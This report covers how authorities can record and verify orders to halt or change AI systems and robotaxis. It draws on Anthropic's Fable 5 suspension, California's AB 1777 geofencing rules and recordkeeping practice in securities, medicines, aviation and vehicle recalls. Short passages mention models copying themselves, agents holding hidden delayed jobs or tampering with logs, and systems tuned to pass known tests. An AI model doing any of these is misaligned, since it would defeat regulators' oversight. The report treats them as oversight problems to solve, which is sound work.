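Even a fingerprint of the model's weights could have missed the change to Fable, because Anthropic's new classifier may not have changed those weights. The fingerprint might also fail to distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

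The company should instead list everything that shapes the system's behaviour: the weights, the classifiers and their thresholds, the standing instructions, the tools, the software version and the other settings. It can then fingerprint the whole list before and after the change. An auditor with both lists can see what changed. However, the fingerprints only identify files that the company holds. An inspector needs access to the servers to confirm that the system is using those files to serve customers.

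To check whether the change worked, the authority and the company need to agree on tests. They should run these tests on the old version too, because a test that the faulty version passes cannot detect the fault. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable. The tests should also include harmless requests, since Anthropic's new classifier blocked more routine coding work than before.

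In the pharmacy case, the regulator required 200 test renewals without an error. If the agent still got 1% of renewals wrong, it would have about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of passing. The regulator would need 299 faultless renewals to bring that chance below 5%. Khan does a similar calculation for agents' plans: a fault that occurs in 3% of runs has a 4.8% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the errors are independent. A company could also tune its system to pass tests it has seen, so the authority should keep some of them secret.

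Each test result should record which model answered. When Fable's safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and a tester who didn't know this might attribute the answer to Fable. AWS charges Opus prices for these answers, so the bill can help confirm which model responded.

### Published weights

If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The company can take down the download page, but it cannot remove copies from other people's disks. It can therefore only partly obey an order to recall the model.

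The authority should order steps the company can take, such as to stop distributing the files, ask the websites that host copies to remove them, and warn the users it knows about. The record can then include the fingerprint of every published file, the number of downloads, when the company removed its page, and how each host replied. If someone later finds a copy, the fingerprint shows whether it is the same file. A modified or compressed copy has a different fingerprint, so investigators would have to compare its behaviour with the original's, which can establish only a probable match.

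The entry for effect should state when distribution stopped and that an unknown number of copies remain. This matters to the authority as well as the company. An official who knows that 40,000 people have the files may decide that warning potential victims is more useful than issuing another order.

### Proving that a system is not running

An inspector can disprove a company's claim to have halted a model by finding one server that still runs it, but can't fully prove the claim by finding idle servers, however many there are. Zhu and Wang prove a version of this for agents. If an outside service doesn't list its outstanding jobs and has no way to block them, an inspector will see the same evidence whether the service has finished or still holds a delayed job. Certifying the halt on that evidence will sometimes be wrong, but never certifying it will sometimes deny the company a certificate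 it deserves.

The number of places to search may also grow. According to Anthropic research published in October and cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Neither the company nor its resellers would have a list of those copies.

The four main kinds of evidence have different gaps:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
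|---|---|---|
| The company's statement | Who did what, including inside the company | Anything the company doesn't know or wants to hide |
| Outside test queries | That one route refuses one account at one moment | Other routes, favoured customers, internal use, the same model under another name |
| Usage and billing records | When customers' use fell to zero | Free or internal use that nobody meters |
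| Hardware measurements | Whether particular machines are busy, or what they have loaded | Machines that nobody measures |

Outside queries take little effort and need no cooperation. During the suspension, AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* reported the results of automatic checks every five minutes on Anthropic's own interface and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. These checks could have detected an early return on either route, but not one on Bedrock alone. A query can also fail for reasons other than a suspension. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported that on 23 June a fault raised error rates across several Claude models that nobody had ordered Anthropic to suspend. A tester should therefore also send the same query to a model that ought to be working.

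Internal use is harder to check. The June directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but a spokesperson declined to comment on whether foreign-born staff would lose access, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. To check whether they had, an inspector would need the company's internal access logs, because outside queries and customers' bills don't show what employees can use.

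A reseller's billing records are valuable because the model's provider does not control them. If Anthropic reported a cut-off at 18:40 and a reseller's meter showed Fable producing text at 19:10, someone would have to explain the difference. Logs of prompts and outputs reveal more but may not last. Anthropic deleted Fable's after 30 days, so those from the day of the order could have been gone by mid-July. Since September, GitHub has been sending some approved business customers' Fable requests to servers that retain no content (GitHub, 2026). This protects customers' privacy, but it may leave an authority with only usage counts and bills as evidence.

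Evidence from hardware is difficult to fake, but it is easy to misread. If a company's servers ran only the halted model, their electricity use should drop when it stops. But the company may load another model onto the same chips within minutes, and power use would then change little. Some chips can produce a signed statement of the software they have loaded, but this proves only what one chip is running. Blycha and colleagues also describe an NVIDIA platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent. A log on that hardware should be harder for the agent to tamper with, though it would cover only agents on the platform.

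Because of these gaps, an inspector should record what was checked and what was found, rather than "system not running". For example, an entry could read "no answer on nine routes, tested every five minutes from 19:00 on Friday to 19:00 on Saturday, while a comparison model answered normally; two resellers' meters at zero since 18:52; internal use not checked". If someone later finds the model running on a tenth route, the entry will still be true, and it will show what was left unchecked.

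## Instructing vehicles, robots and other machines

A server can stop responding without endangering anyone nearby, but a car or factory robot takes time to stop and may hurt people while stopping or block their way afterwards. An order to a machine should therefore specify how and where to stop, and the record should show where each machine ended up.

### Ways of stopping a machine

A car that brakes fairly hard, at 5 metres per second squared, needs 2.2 seconds and about 12 metres to stop from 25 mph. From 65 mph it needs almost six seconds and 84 metres. Where a machine stops can matter more than how quickly it stops. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that drives on, and a drone that switches off its motors in the air may fall on someone.

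IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What happens | A robot arm holding a heavy part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine's motors lose power immediately | The arm may sag or drop the part if its brakes are weak |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, then the motors lose power | The arm can slow down smoothly before its brakes take over |
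| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the motors keep their power | The arm holds the part in the air and could move again |

A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action, usually pressing a red button, to avert danger. Under the standard, it must be a category 0 or 1 stop, which cuts power, because a machine that still has power might move while someone is reaching into it. The designer chooses between the two categories by assessing the risks. Resetting the button must not restart the machine; restarting requires a separate command. The record of an order therefore needs both the time the authority lifted the order and the time someone restarted the machine.

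An order to "stop the robots" could fall into any of the three categories. An inspector who wants to make a warehouse safe for people to enter should order the company to cut power to the robots' motors, and the company should record when each robot's motors lost power.

Driverless cars have a comparable safe state, called the minimal risk condition. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the test rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not require the car to leave the road, so a car stopped in the middle of a junction could meet it. The DMV's rules for commercial services, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require companies to describe how a car would move out of the traffic lanes after a failure, but only "to the extent practicable".

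### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

In December 2025, a power cut left nearly 130,000 people in San Francisco without electricity and put out the traffic lights in about a third of the city. Driverless cars stopped in junctions and blocked major streets, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. City officials could not reach Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, until Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned personally, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

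Each car may have been in a safe state by its own standard, but together they could have held up ambulances and fire engines. An official order for every robotaxi in the city to stop immediately might have had much the same result.

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on the city's waterfront. Organisers had planned a geofence, a boundary on a digital map meant to keep cars out of an area, but several robotaxis still stalled in traffic lanes. Some removals took three to four hours because the tow trucks were stuck in the same jam. Waymo said its cars' batteries had died in the traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*. A car stuck in a jam like that could not have obeyed an order to leave.

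Robotaxis stalled again during heavy rain in November. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stopped in a flooded crosswalk and another that sat in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. Waymo suspended the service that day and again at 4am on 23 November, before the next storms. Halting service before the streets flood gives cars time to finish their trips and park.

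The second November pause followed several days of talks with the city, but the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes Lurie as saying "we appreciate their decision". So the record should list the pause as voluntary.

Emergency crews also have the opposite problem of cars that keep moving when they should stay away. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that on 8 July the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent developers a letter warning about driverless cars that had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. A week earlier, California had given its emergency officials a way to order such cars out of an area.

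### California's emergency geofencing messages

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to send a company an emergency geofencing message, which directs its driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), known as AB 1777, gives them this power.

Dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews can all give this order by message, and the law's list of officials is open-ended, so far more people can give it than can halt an AI system under the EU AI Act. They may use any "commonly available communication methods", which seem to include phone calls and texts.

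The message must identify a location, which can be an address, a junction or coordinates, and state how long the restriction will initially last. The official bases that duration on a reasonable assessment of the emergency and can extend it later. The message does not have to include reasons, a reference number or the sender's name. Leaving out the reasons makes sense when a building is on fire, but a dispatch system could add the reference number and sender's name automatically.

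If a dispatcher names only a junction and a duration, such as "Fifth and Main, two hours", the company has to guess how many blocks to clear. The law does not require the company to read the instruction back, but the company should tell the dispatcher what boundary it intends to apply.

AB 1777 covers only sudden, unexpected events, which seems to rule out festivals. In October 2026, the city restricted robotaxis in part of the northern waterfront from 10am to 6pm on three days of Fleet Week. CBS News' report gives no legal basis for the restriction. It says that robotaxis would be unable to enter the area, but also that the boundaries applied to pick-ups and drop-offs. A car driving through without stopping would break only the first rule, so an order should state which one applies.

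Before officials can send messages, they must also give notice that they want to use the system, and a company then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. An official who gave notice on the day the law took effect might have had to wait until mid-August, well after the fireworks.

#### The 30-second rule

A company must run a free emergency phone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and answer calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the status of all the cars and be able to immobilise one, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. An official near a car must also be able to reach such a person through the car's voice device within 30 seconds.

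This rule addresses the trouble officials had reaching Waymo during the power cut. But when a dispatcher gives a geofencing message by phone, the time of receipt can be unclear. The company might answer at 18:00:20 and the dispatcher might finish describing the area at 18:00:55, and the law does not specify which time starts the next deadline. The later time is more sensible, because the company cannot direct its cars out of an area it does not yet know.

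#### What the two-minute limit covers

Within two minutes of receiving a message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. Neither the law nor the regulations set a deadline for the cars to leave.

The two-minute rule is easy to misread. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis*, a critical article on the law, treats two minutes as the time allowed for clearing the area. The state's announcement, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is more accurate about the limit, but also says that any car inside the area must exit and no others may enter. It warns that a company's permit could be restricted or suspended for violations.

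At 25 mph a car covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so a company could meet the limit even if one of its cars was more than a kilometre from the emergency when the message arrived and then drove into it.

Measuring when a company sends the command makes sense because the company controls that but not the traffic. A two-minute limit on departure would have been impossible to meet on 4 July, and might tempt companies to program risky manoeuvres. But the state could require companies to report when each car left without setting a deadline.

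### How an avoidance area ends

The regulations call the place that cars must leave or avoid an "avoidance area". The April 2025 draft, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), barred driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message authorised travel to resume. Commenters objected that this went beyond AB 1777. The DMV agreed and rewrote the definition, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The final version requires the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for the stated duration, or longer if the official extends it.

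The draft would have produced a release message with a sender and a time. Under the final rule, an area can reopen automatically, so an auditor has to calculate the release time from the starting time and the duration. The rule does not specify whether the duration starts when the official sends the message, when the company receives it or when the company directs its cars. An official can avoid this problem by writing "until 19:30" instead of "for 90 minutes".

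Each extension needs its own entry with its arrival time. If an extension arrives after the area has expired, cars may already be returning and the company will have to direct them out again. The final text has no procedure for ending an area early, so officials have a reason to choose a short duration and extend it. But a busy official may forget to extend it, and cars could then return while firefighters are still in the street. Under the draft, forgetting to reopen an area would only have kept robotaxis away too long. The draft would therefore have been safer for emergency crews, and it would have produced a clearer record, though the DMV may have had no power to adopt it.

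When the DMV itself restricts a company's permit, someone does have to decide when to release the restriction. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the order will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The record of the order's release should include Waymo's evidence, the DMV's review and the decision.

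The DMV did not announce this order until 17 November. Engadget then described the restriction as a day old, and on 23 November the Los Angeles Times described it as less than a week old. Anyone who relied on either report would date the order about six days too late. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in other states, which the order did not require, so the record should list the two decisions separately.

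### A warehouse fire and four cars

Suppose a warehouse catches fire in a California city. At 17:59:50 a dispatcher sends a robotaxi company a message to keep its cars at least 400 metres from a junction until 19:30. The message arrives at 18:00:00. An employee repeats the boundary at 18:00:50 and the dispatcher confirms it. At 18:01:35 the company's server sends the command to the fleet.

| Car | Position at 18:00:00 | Car's acknowledgement | Exit from the area |
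|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inside, moving freely | 18:01:36 | 18:02:14 |
| 2 | 900 metres outside, heading in at 25 mph | 18:01:36 | 18:02:25, after entering at 18:01:21 |
| 3 | Inside, stuck behind a fire engine | 18:01:37 | 18:19:40 |
| 4 | Inside, without signal | None | 18:31:05, with a technician driving |

The company took 95 seconds to issue the command, 25 seconds less than the two-minute limit, so ordinary clock errors would not change the result under the interval test. But the last car left 31 minutes after the message arrived.

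Car 2 entered the area 81 seconds after the company received the message, but the company still complied with the law. If the company had sent the command after 60 seconds, the car would have been about 230 metres short of the boundary and could have turned away. The record should therefore include entries into the area as well as exits.

Car 3's acknowledgement proves that its software received the command, but the car could not move until the fire engine did. If the record stopped at 18:01:37, the street would appear to have been clear for the fire chief 18 minutes before it was.

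#### The car without signal

Car 4 lost its connection under a railway viaduct at 17:58:12. No command can reach a disconnected car, so it can only follow instructions it already has. The DMV's rules require companies to describe in their permit applications how a car responds to a lost connection, but do not specify what the response must be. The car could reach the fire if it drives on, or block a hydrant if it stops. Car 4 pulled over and waited.

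Until someone finds the car, the company's entry should read "last contact 17:58:12, inside the area, current position unknown". It would be dangerous to count the car as gone just because it no longer appears on the company's map. When the car reconnects, it can upload its stored positions, and the record should mark these as received late.

One could design the cars to stop unless the company renews their permission every minute. This would work well for software agents that make payments, because an agent that loses contact can simply stop paying. But a phone network failure could leave the whole fleet standing in traffic, much as cars stood in junctions during the power cut. It seems better to let a car that loses contact continue to a safe parking place, even though that gives officials less control over it.

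Companies choose whether to send a technician to drive the car out. Existing California law does not require them to provide help at the scene, according to Conklin (2026) in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. SB 1246, which would set standards for local incident technicians, was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly in August 2026. Technicians could also improve the record by noting when they arrived and where they found the car.

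### Whether anyone must log the messages

Neither AB 1777 nor the DMV's final regulations require companies or emergency agencies to keep a log of geofencing messages. The closest requirement is the report on immobilised vehicles, which companies file monthly for driverless tests and quarterly for commercial services. An immobilised vehicle has stopped in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it, on site or remotely, or to retrieve it.

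For commercial fleets, the report includes the time, the coordinates, how long the car stood there and how someone moved it. It also records whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. These details are useful evidence of a stop that went wrong, but the form has no field for a geofencing message. In the warehouse case, cars 1 and 2 would not appear in the report, although car 2 drove towards a fire.

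The DMV can also demand a company's records of its dealings with emergency services. That power helps only if the company kept them, and the regulations set no retention period for geofencing messages. A log of these messages would need to include each message, its number and sender, the boundary the company applied, the time of the command, and each car's acknowledgement, entry and exit. Most of this would be easy to record automatically.

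No use of the power has been publicly confirmed. About three weeks after the law took effect, Live in the Future wrote that nobody had yet issued a message, but it gave no source and misread the two-minute rule. Later news reports about the stalled cars in San Francisco do not mention a message. This is weak evidence that officials have never sent one, because a message that worked would leave no public trace.

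Outsiders can reconstruct a boundary only roughly. In June 2025, Waymo closed much of central San Francisco to its own cars after protesters had burned several of them in Los Angeles. A San Francisco engineer, Riley Walz, mapped the closed zone by checking which drop-off points Waymo's app rejected. Field tests for The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo no-go zones* (2025) suggested the map was accurate, though Waymo had not confirmed it. The same method could show when a company stopped taking bookings for an avoidance area, but not when its last car left.

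### On-board recorders

California requires driverless cars to carry a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The recorder stores the data in a read-only format, and the company must keep it for three years. In commercial services, the data must cover every function that the automated driving system controls. Investigators can use the data to work out what the car detected before the collision.

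The rule applies only to collisions. None of the four cars in the warehouse case hit anything, so the company would not have to save any sensor data. Even after a crash, 30 seconds of data may not be enough. If car 2 had struck a firefighter at 18:02:10, the required data could begin at 18:01:40, which is 19 seconds after the car entered the area and five seconds after the company's command. The sensor data might show the firefighter clearly but would not show when the company learned of the fire.

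The DMV's freeway order shows the same gap. The DMV cited three Waymo cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101, but Waymo said its recent encounters with construction zones on that road had caused no injuries or collisions. The collision rule would therefore not have required Waymo to preserve the sensor data from incidents serious enough for the DMV to bar Waymo from every freeway in the state.

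United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a recorder that notes the date and time of certain events, whether or not there is a crash. These include the system switching on or off and starting a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. California could require a similar entry whenever a car receives an instruction from outside. The order's number and the times the car received it and left the area would need very little storage, so companies could keep them for years without keeping video of passengers and passers-by.

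### Software and machines compared

The software entries below are written for a service that runs on servers, where a halt passes through several states. A robot controlled from a data centre belongs in both columns, and an order to stop it needs evidence from both the server and the machine.

| | Software | Vehicles, robots and other machines |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A service can refuse new requests within seconds, but queued work and resellers may take hours | Every machine needs time to brake, and may also have to drive away or wait for a tow truck |
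| Reversibility | The company can usually restart the service, but may be unable to recover payments or messages already sent | Someone may have to inspect, reset or move the machine, and an injury may be permanent |
| Safe state | Usually off, unless people depend on the service | Depends on the place and the task: a parked car is usually safe, but a car on a railway crossing is not |
| Proof of effect | Other companies' logs, test queries and bills | Position logs, cameras and people at the scene |
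| Copies | Unknown copies may run elsewhere | The company can count its machines, but may lose contact with one |
| Bystanders | Customers lose a service, often far from the server | The stop itself can injure people nearby or block an ambulance |

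## Record-keeping rules from securities, medicines, aircraft and recalls

After engineers halt or change an AI system, someone has to record what they did and keep the record for inspectors. In the United States, securities brokers, drug makers, aircraft owners and carmakers have kept similar records under detailed rules for decades. Some of these rules would suit AI orders almost word for word, but others would produce tidy files that prove very little.

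### A test for borrowing a practice

A record-keeping practice from another field is worth borrowing if it solves a problem that orders about AI also raise, and if the conditions that make it work also hold for AI. For the practice to work, the authority has to know who must keep the record, and both sides need an identifier that always refers to the same thing. Someone must also have the power to inspect the record, and its keeper must face consequences for missing or false entries.

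| Condition | Where it holds for AI | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known addressee | A company that runs a model as a service | Anonymous people who downloaded published weights |
| Stable identifier | A fingerprint of the system's files and settings | Product names such as Fable 5, which kept its name when its safeguards changed |
| Power to inspect | The EU's AI Office can demand documents from companies it supervises | Suppliers abroad that no authority supervises |
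| Penalty | Fines under the EU AI Act or US export law | Requests with no legal power behind them |

A practice that fails one condition may still be useful if a new law can meet that condition. For example, a legislature can create a power to inspect, but it cannot ensure that officials can find the owner of every downloaded copy of a model.

### Broker-dealer records

A broker under investigation and an AI company that ignored a halt order both have a motive to destroy or alter evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 in 1940 to standardise brokers' records, according to the SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025). Rule 17a-3 specifies which records brokers must make, and Rule 17a-4 specifies how they must keep them.

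The current text is in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. Brokers must keep their main ledgers for six years and their business communications for three. They may store electronic records in either of two ways:

- Write-once storage holds records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase.
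- An audit trail lets staff change a record, but logs every modification and deletion with its time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The system must keep enough information to re-create the original.

The SEC added the audit-trail option in 2022, and the amendments (Federal Register, 2022) applied to brokers from May 2023. The SEC explained that many firms would be able to use their existing business systems. An AI company could use both methods: write-once storage for the text of an order, which never changes, and an audit trail for the file on how staff carried it out, which will grow and need corrections.

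The rule's provisions on access would be just as useful, because AI companies, like brokers, store records on other companies' servers and sometimes go out of business. A broker must be able to produce any record immediately, in a form that both people and computers can read. A senior executive or an unaffiliated third party must sign a promise to supply the records if the firm fails to. A cloud company that stores the records must file its own undertaking to let the SEC examine them. A broker that stops trading must still keep its records for the rest of the required period.

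The rule protects only records that enter the system. In December 2021, the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage business $125 million because employees, including supervisors, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had not preserved the messages. Better storage would not have helped, because the messages never entered the system. A system like this could also have missed the phone calls between Anthropic and US officials on 12 June 2026.

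Rule 17a-4 can therefore be adapted to orders about AI systems with three changes. Both the company and the authority should write a note of every call about an order. The company should regularly send fingerprints of its audit trail to an outside witness, because it runs the system that logs the changes. It should also keep communications about an order for six years, rather than the three required of brokers, because the AI Office has five years to act against an infringement.

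### Medicines records that keep their earlier entries

A laboratory technician whose batch of medicine fails a purity test might repeat the test until the batch passes and save only the last result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to prevent this through Part 11 of its regulations. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires a company's computers to generate a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every operator action that creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

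In the invented pharmacy case, suppose an employee enters 10:00 as the time of the last renewal and corrects it to 10:40 when the pharmacies' logs arrive. An inspector would see both times, who made the correction and when. This also protects the employee, who can fix an honest mistake without appearing to hide it. The rule does not require a reason for the change, but the company should add one, such as "pharmacy logs received", so the inspector knows why the time changed.

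Two of the rule's other controls are well suited to recording orders. Where appropriate, the software must enforce the permitted sequence of steps, so it could keep an order open until someone has verified it. The company must also limit access to authorised individuals, which would keep AI agents from editing the order's record.

An audit trail that recorded every click would make the important entries hard to find. *Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems*, a guide from the consultancy The FDA Group, quotes the FDA's view that a trail should generally cover actions "important enough to memorialize in the electronic record itself". For an order, the trail would cover the seven moments from issue to release, the evidence for each, and any corrections.

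Part 11 has been in force since 1997, but companies still apply it badly. Buta, in an article for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, calls the audit-trail clause one of the most under-implemented requirements for computer systems in the industry. Many teams treat the clause as met once their software logs who changed what and when, and inspectors who look further soon find gaps. This is a general judgement, not a finding against a named company. If an administrator can switch the trail off and nobody reads it, it may stay off for months before anyone notices.

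This practice can be applied unchanged to the record of an order. It protects the file about the AI system, not the system itself, so it works even if the model version changes. The order's number identifies the file, and the law that authorizes orders can add inspections and penalties.

### Airworthiness directives

An airworthiness directive is a binding instruction from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. It closely resembles an order to change an AI system, because the aircraft usually goes back into service and its owner may have to prove compliance years later.

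eCFR's *Maintenance records* requires the owner or operator to record the status of each applicable directive separately. The table shows how the pharmacy company could adapt the entries for an order to correct its dosing table.

| Aircraft record | Pharmacy company's record |
|---|---|
| Directive's number and revision date | Order's number and the date of its latest amendment |
| Method of compliance | Corrected dosing table installed in version 4.3; 200 test renewals passed |
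| Time and date of the next action, if the work recurs | Repeat the tests before each new version goes live |
| Signature and certificate number of the person who approved the return to service | Name and signature of the engineer who approved the change |

An aircraft's owner may discard most routine maintenance records after a year, but must keep the list of directives and give it to any buyer. AI companies need a similar rule. If a hospital group took over the pharmacy company's agent without knowing that a regulator had ordered a correction, its engineers might restore the old dosing table.

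The FAA can inspect these records. Its advisory circular *AC 43-9C* (1998) warns that missing or insufficient records may invalidate an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. An AI law could likewise turn an order to change a system into an order to halt it if the company cannot show how it complied.

Record-keepers have tried to save work with a general statement that an aircraft complies with all directives to date. FAA's *Easter Precision Design 2016 Legal Interpretation* (2016) rejected such a "blanket statement" because the rule requires an entry for each directive. If one sentence covers forty directives, a later mechanic can't tell how anyone complied with any of them. An AI company's statement that it had "implemented all government directives as of 1 July" would likewise not show how it had complied with each one.

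The aircraft practice would work for AI systems if the law changed the identifier and the trigger for the next action. An aircraft keeps its serial number for decades, but an AI system needs a new fingerprint whenever its files or settings change. Many recurring aircraft directives require action after a set number of flying hours or by a set date, whereas an AI company should repeat its checks when it releases a new version. An AI engineer's signature will also mean less than a mechanic's, because AI engineers have no licence that an authority could take away.

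### Whether a recall notice reached anyone

A company that sends recall notices may not learn whether anyone acted on them, so the FDA expects companies to make effectiveness checks. These checks help verify that all known recipients received the notice and took appropriate action, according to *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness*, from an older FDA manual.

FindLaw's *Recall strategy* reproduces the five levels of checking: the company contacts every recipient at level A, more than 10% but not all at level B, 10% at level C and 2% at level D, and makes no checks at level E. According to eCFR, the company's status reports should include how many recipients it notified, how many did not respond and what the checks found. Recipients should pass the recall on to their own customers where necessary, according to FindLaw's *Recall communications*.

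This would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic depended on cloud companies to cut off Fable 5, and products built on the model had to drop it too. Each reseller's reply could have included the time of its last successful request.

The right level depends on whether the authority wants to measure a problem or find every exception. Suppose the company in the invented payments case notifies its 4,000 customers of a halt and then phones 2% of them, or 80. If 5% of all customers had missed the notice, the chance that the calls would reach none of them is under 2%. But if only one customer had missed it, the chance that the calls would reach that customer is just 2%. A single reseller that still runs a halted model can defeat the order, so the company should contact every reseller and sample only the customers who use the model through them.

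A sample letter from the FDA describes a hypothetical manufacturer that changed a product's ingredients but kept its brand name, so shops may hold both the old formula and the new one. AI companies share this problem, since an order to withdraw "Fable 5" would have been just as unclear once the model had returned in July. The notice and the check should both identify the exact version.

The checks have two weaknesses. According to the FDA's manual, a company may be unable to make them when a recall extends to consumers, and the same would be true for people who had downloaded a model's weights. The recall provisions listed in Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 7* are also guidance, so they are not legally binding. Food producers have a firmer duty under eCFR's *Recall plan*, which requires a written recall plan with procedures for effectiveness checks if their food has a hazard that needs a preventive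 control. Effectiveness checks are suitable for AI if the law makes them compulsory and requires level A for resellers.

### Completion reports and software sent over the air

A US federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires vehicle manufacturers to report each quarter how many vehicles a recall covers, how many they have inspected and repaired, and how many they could not reach. They must break down the unreachable vehicles by reason, such as export, theft or scrapping. They must keep reporting for six quarters or until they have fixed every vehicle, whichever comes first.

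These figures show how poorly recall letters work. *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired vehicles might not be receiving its notices. Manufacturers report a single total for each recall, even if it covers several models and years, so NHTSA cannot easily tell which vehicles are going unrepaired.

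Penalizing owners can help get recalled cars repaired. Australia temporarily barred the registration of cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, which could explode and throw out metal fragments, and its recall reached a completion rate of 99.9%. The Takata recalls received unusual attention, though, so the ban may not be the only reason for the high rate.

#### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo has neither problem, because it owns its robotaxis and can update their software over the air. Its December 2025 recall was voluntary, so it wasn't an intervention order, but it is a good test of what completion figures prove.

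The fault made cars that had stopped for a school bus drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, because the software classified the car as possibly blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. The dates for 2025 come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The dates of the January incidents come from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

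| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release that introduced the fault |
| 22 September | First known incident |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall with NHTSA |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Further school-bus incidents in Austin, Texas |
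| November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Waymo had repaired every vehicle 23 days before it filed this recall. The duty to report ends when every vehicle has the remedy, so Waymo seems to have had to send NHTSA at most one quarterly report. That report doesn't have to mention incidents after the repair, so Waymo could have reported 100% completion in late January without mentioning Austin.

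Most of the incidents that NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update may still have made the behaviour rarer, because the period after it was much longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, and almost a year between the update and the inquiry. Waymo also said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The inquiry is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

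#### The freeway recalls

Waymo's next attempt to fix its software followed a similar course. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo decided on a recall in June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). CBS News reported that California's November ban on freeway driving followed further incidents, which the state said had occurred after Waymo's corrective actions.

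On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, this time before it had a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo had no completed repairs to report, but it had already taken its cars off freeways, so the public was probably safer than a count of completed repairs would indicate.

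The completion report cannot be carried over to AI as proof that an order has worked. A figure of 100% means that every machine has the new software, which belongs in the entry for execution. The entry for effect has to be based on how the machines behave afterwards, and the company should keep reporting for a fixed period after it has updated them all. Nobody can calculate a completion percentage for published weights.

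The list of unreachable vehicles is still worth copying for robots and cars. In the hypothetical warehouse fire, it would show the robotaxi without signal and the reason it couldn't be reached, instead of only counting it in a total.

### Whether AI changes too quickly for these records

An aircraft owner may add a few directives a year to the list, but an AI company might change a model's settings several times a week, and start and delete thousands of copies in an hour. The company could reasonably object that a compliance record for each copy would be out of date before anyone read it, and that keeping these records would take engineers away from safety work.

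The objection is right about copies on servers, but copies with the same files and settings can share one entry that lists where they ran. Waymo's school-bus filing used this method. Waymo knew which software each car had, and the filing gave no part number but identified the faulty software as every release from 20 August up to but not including that of 5 November.

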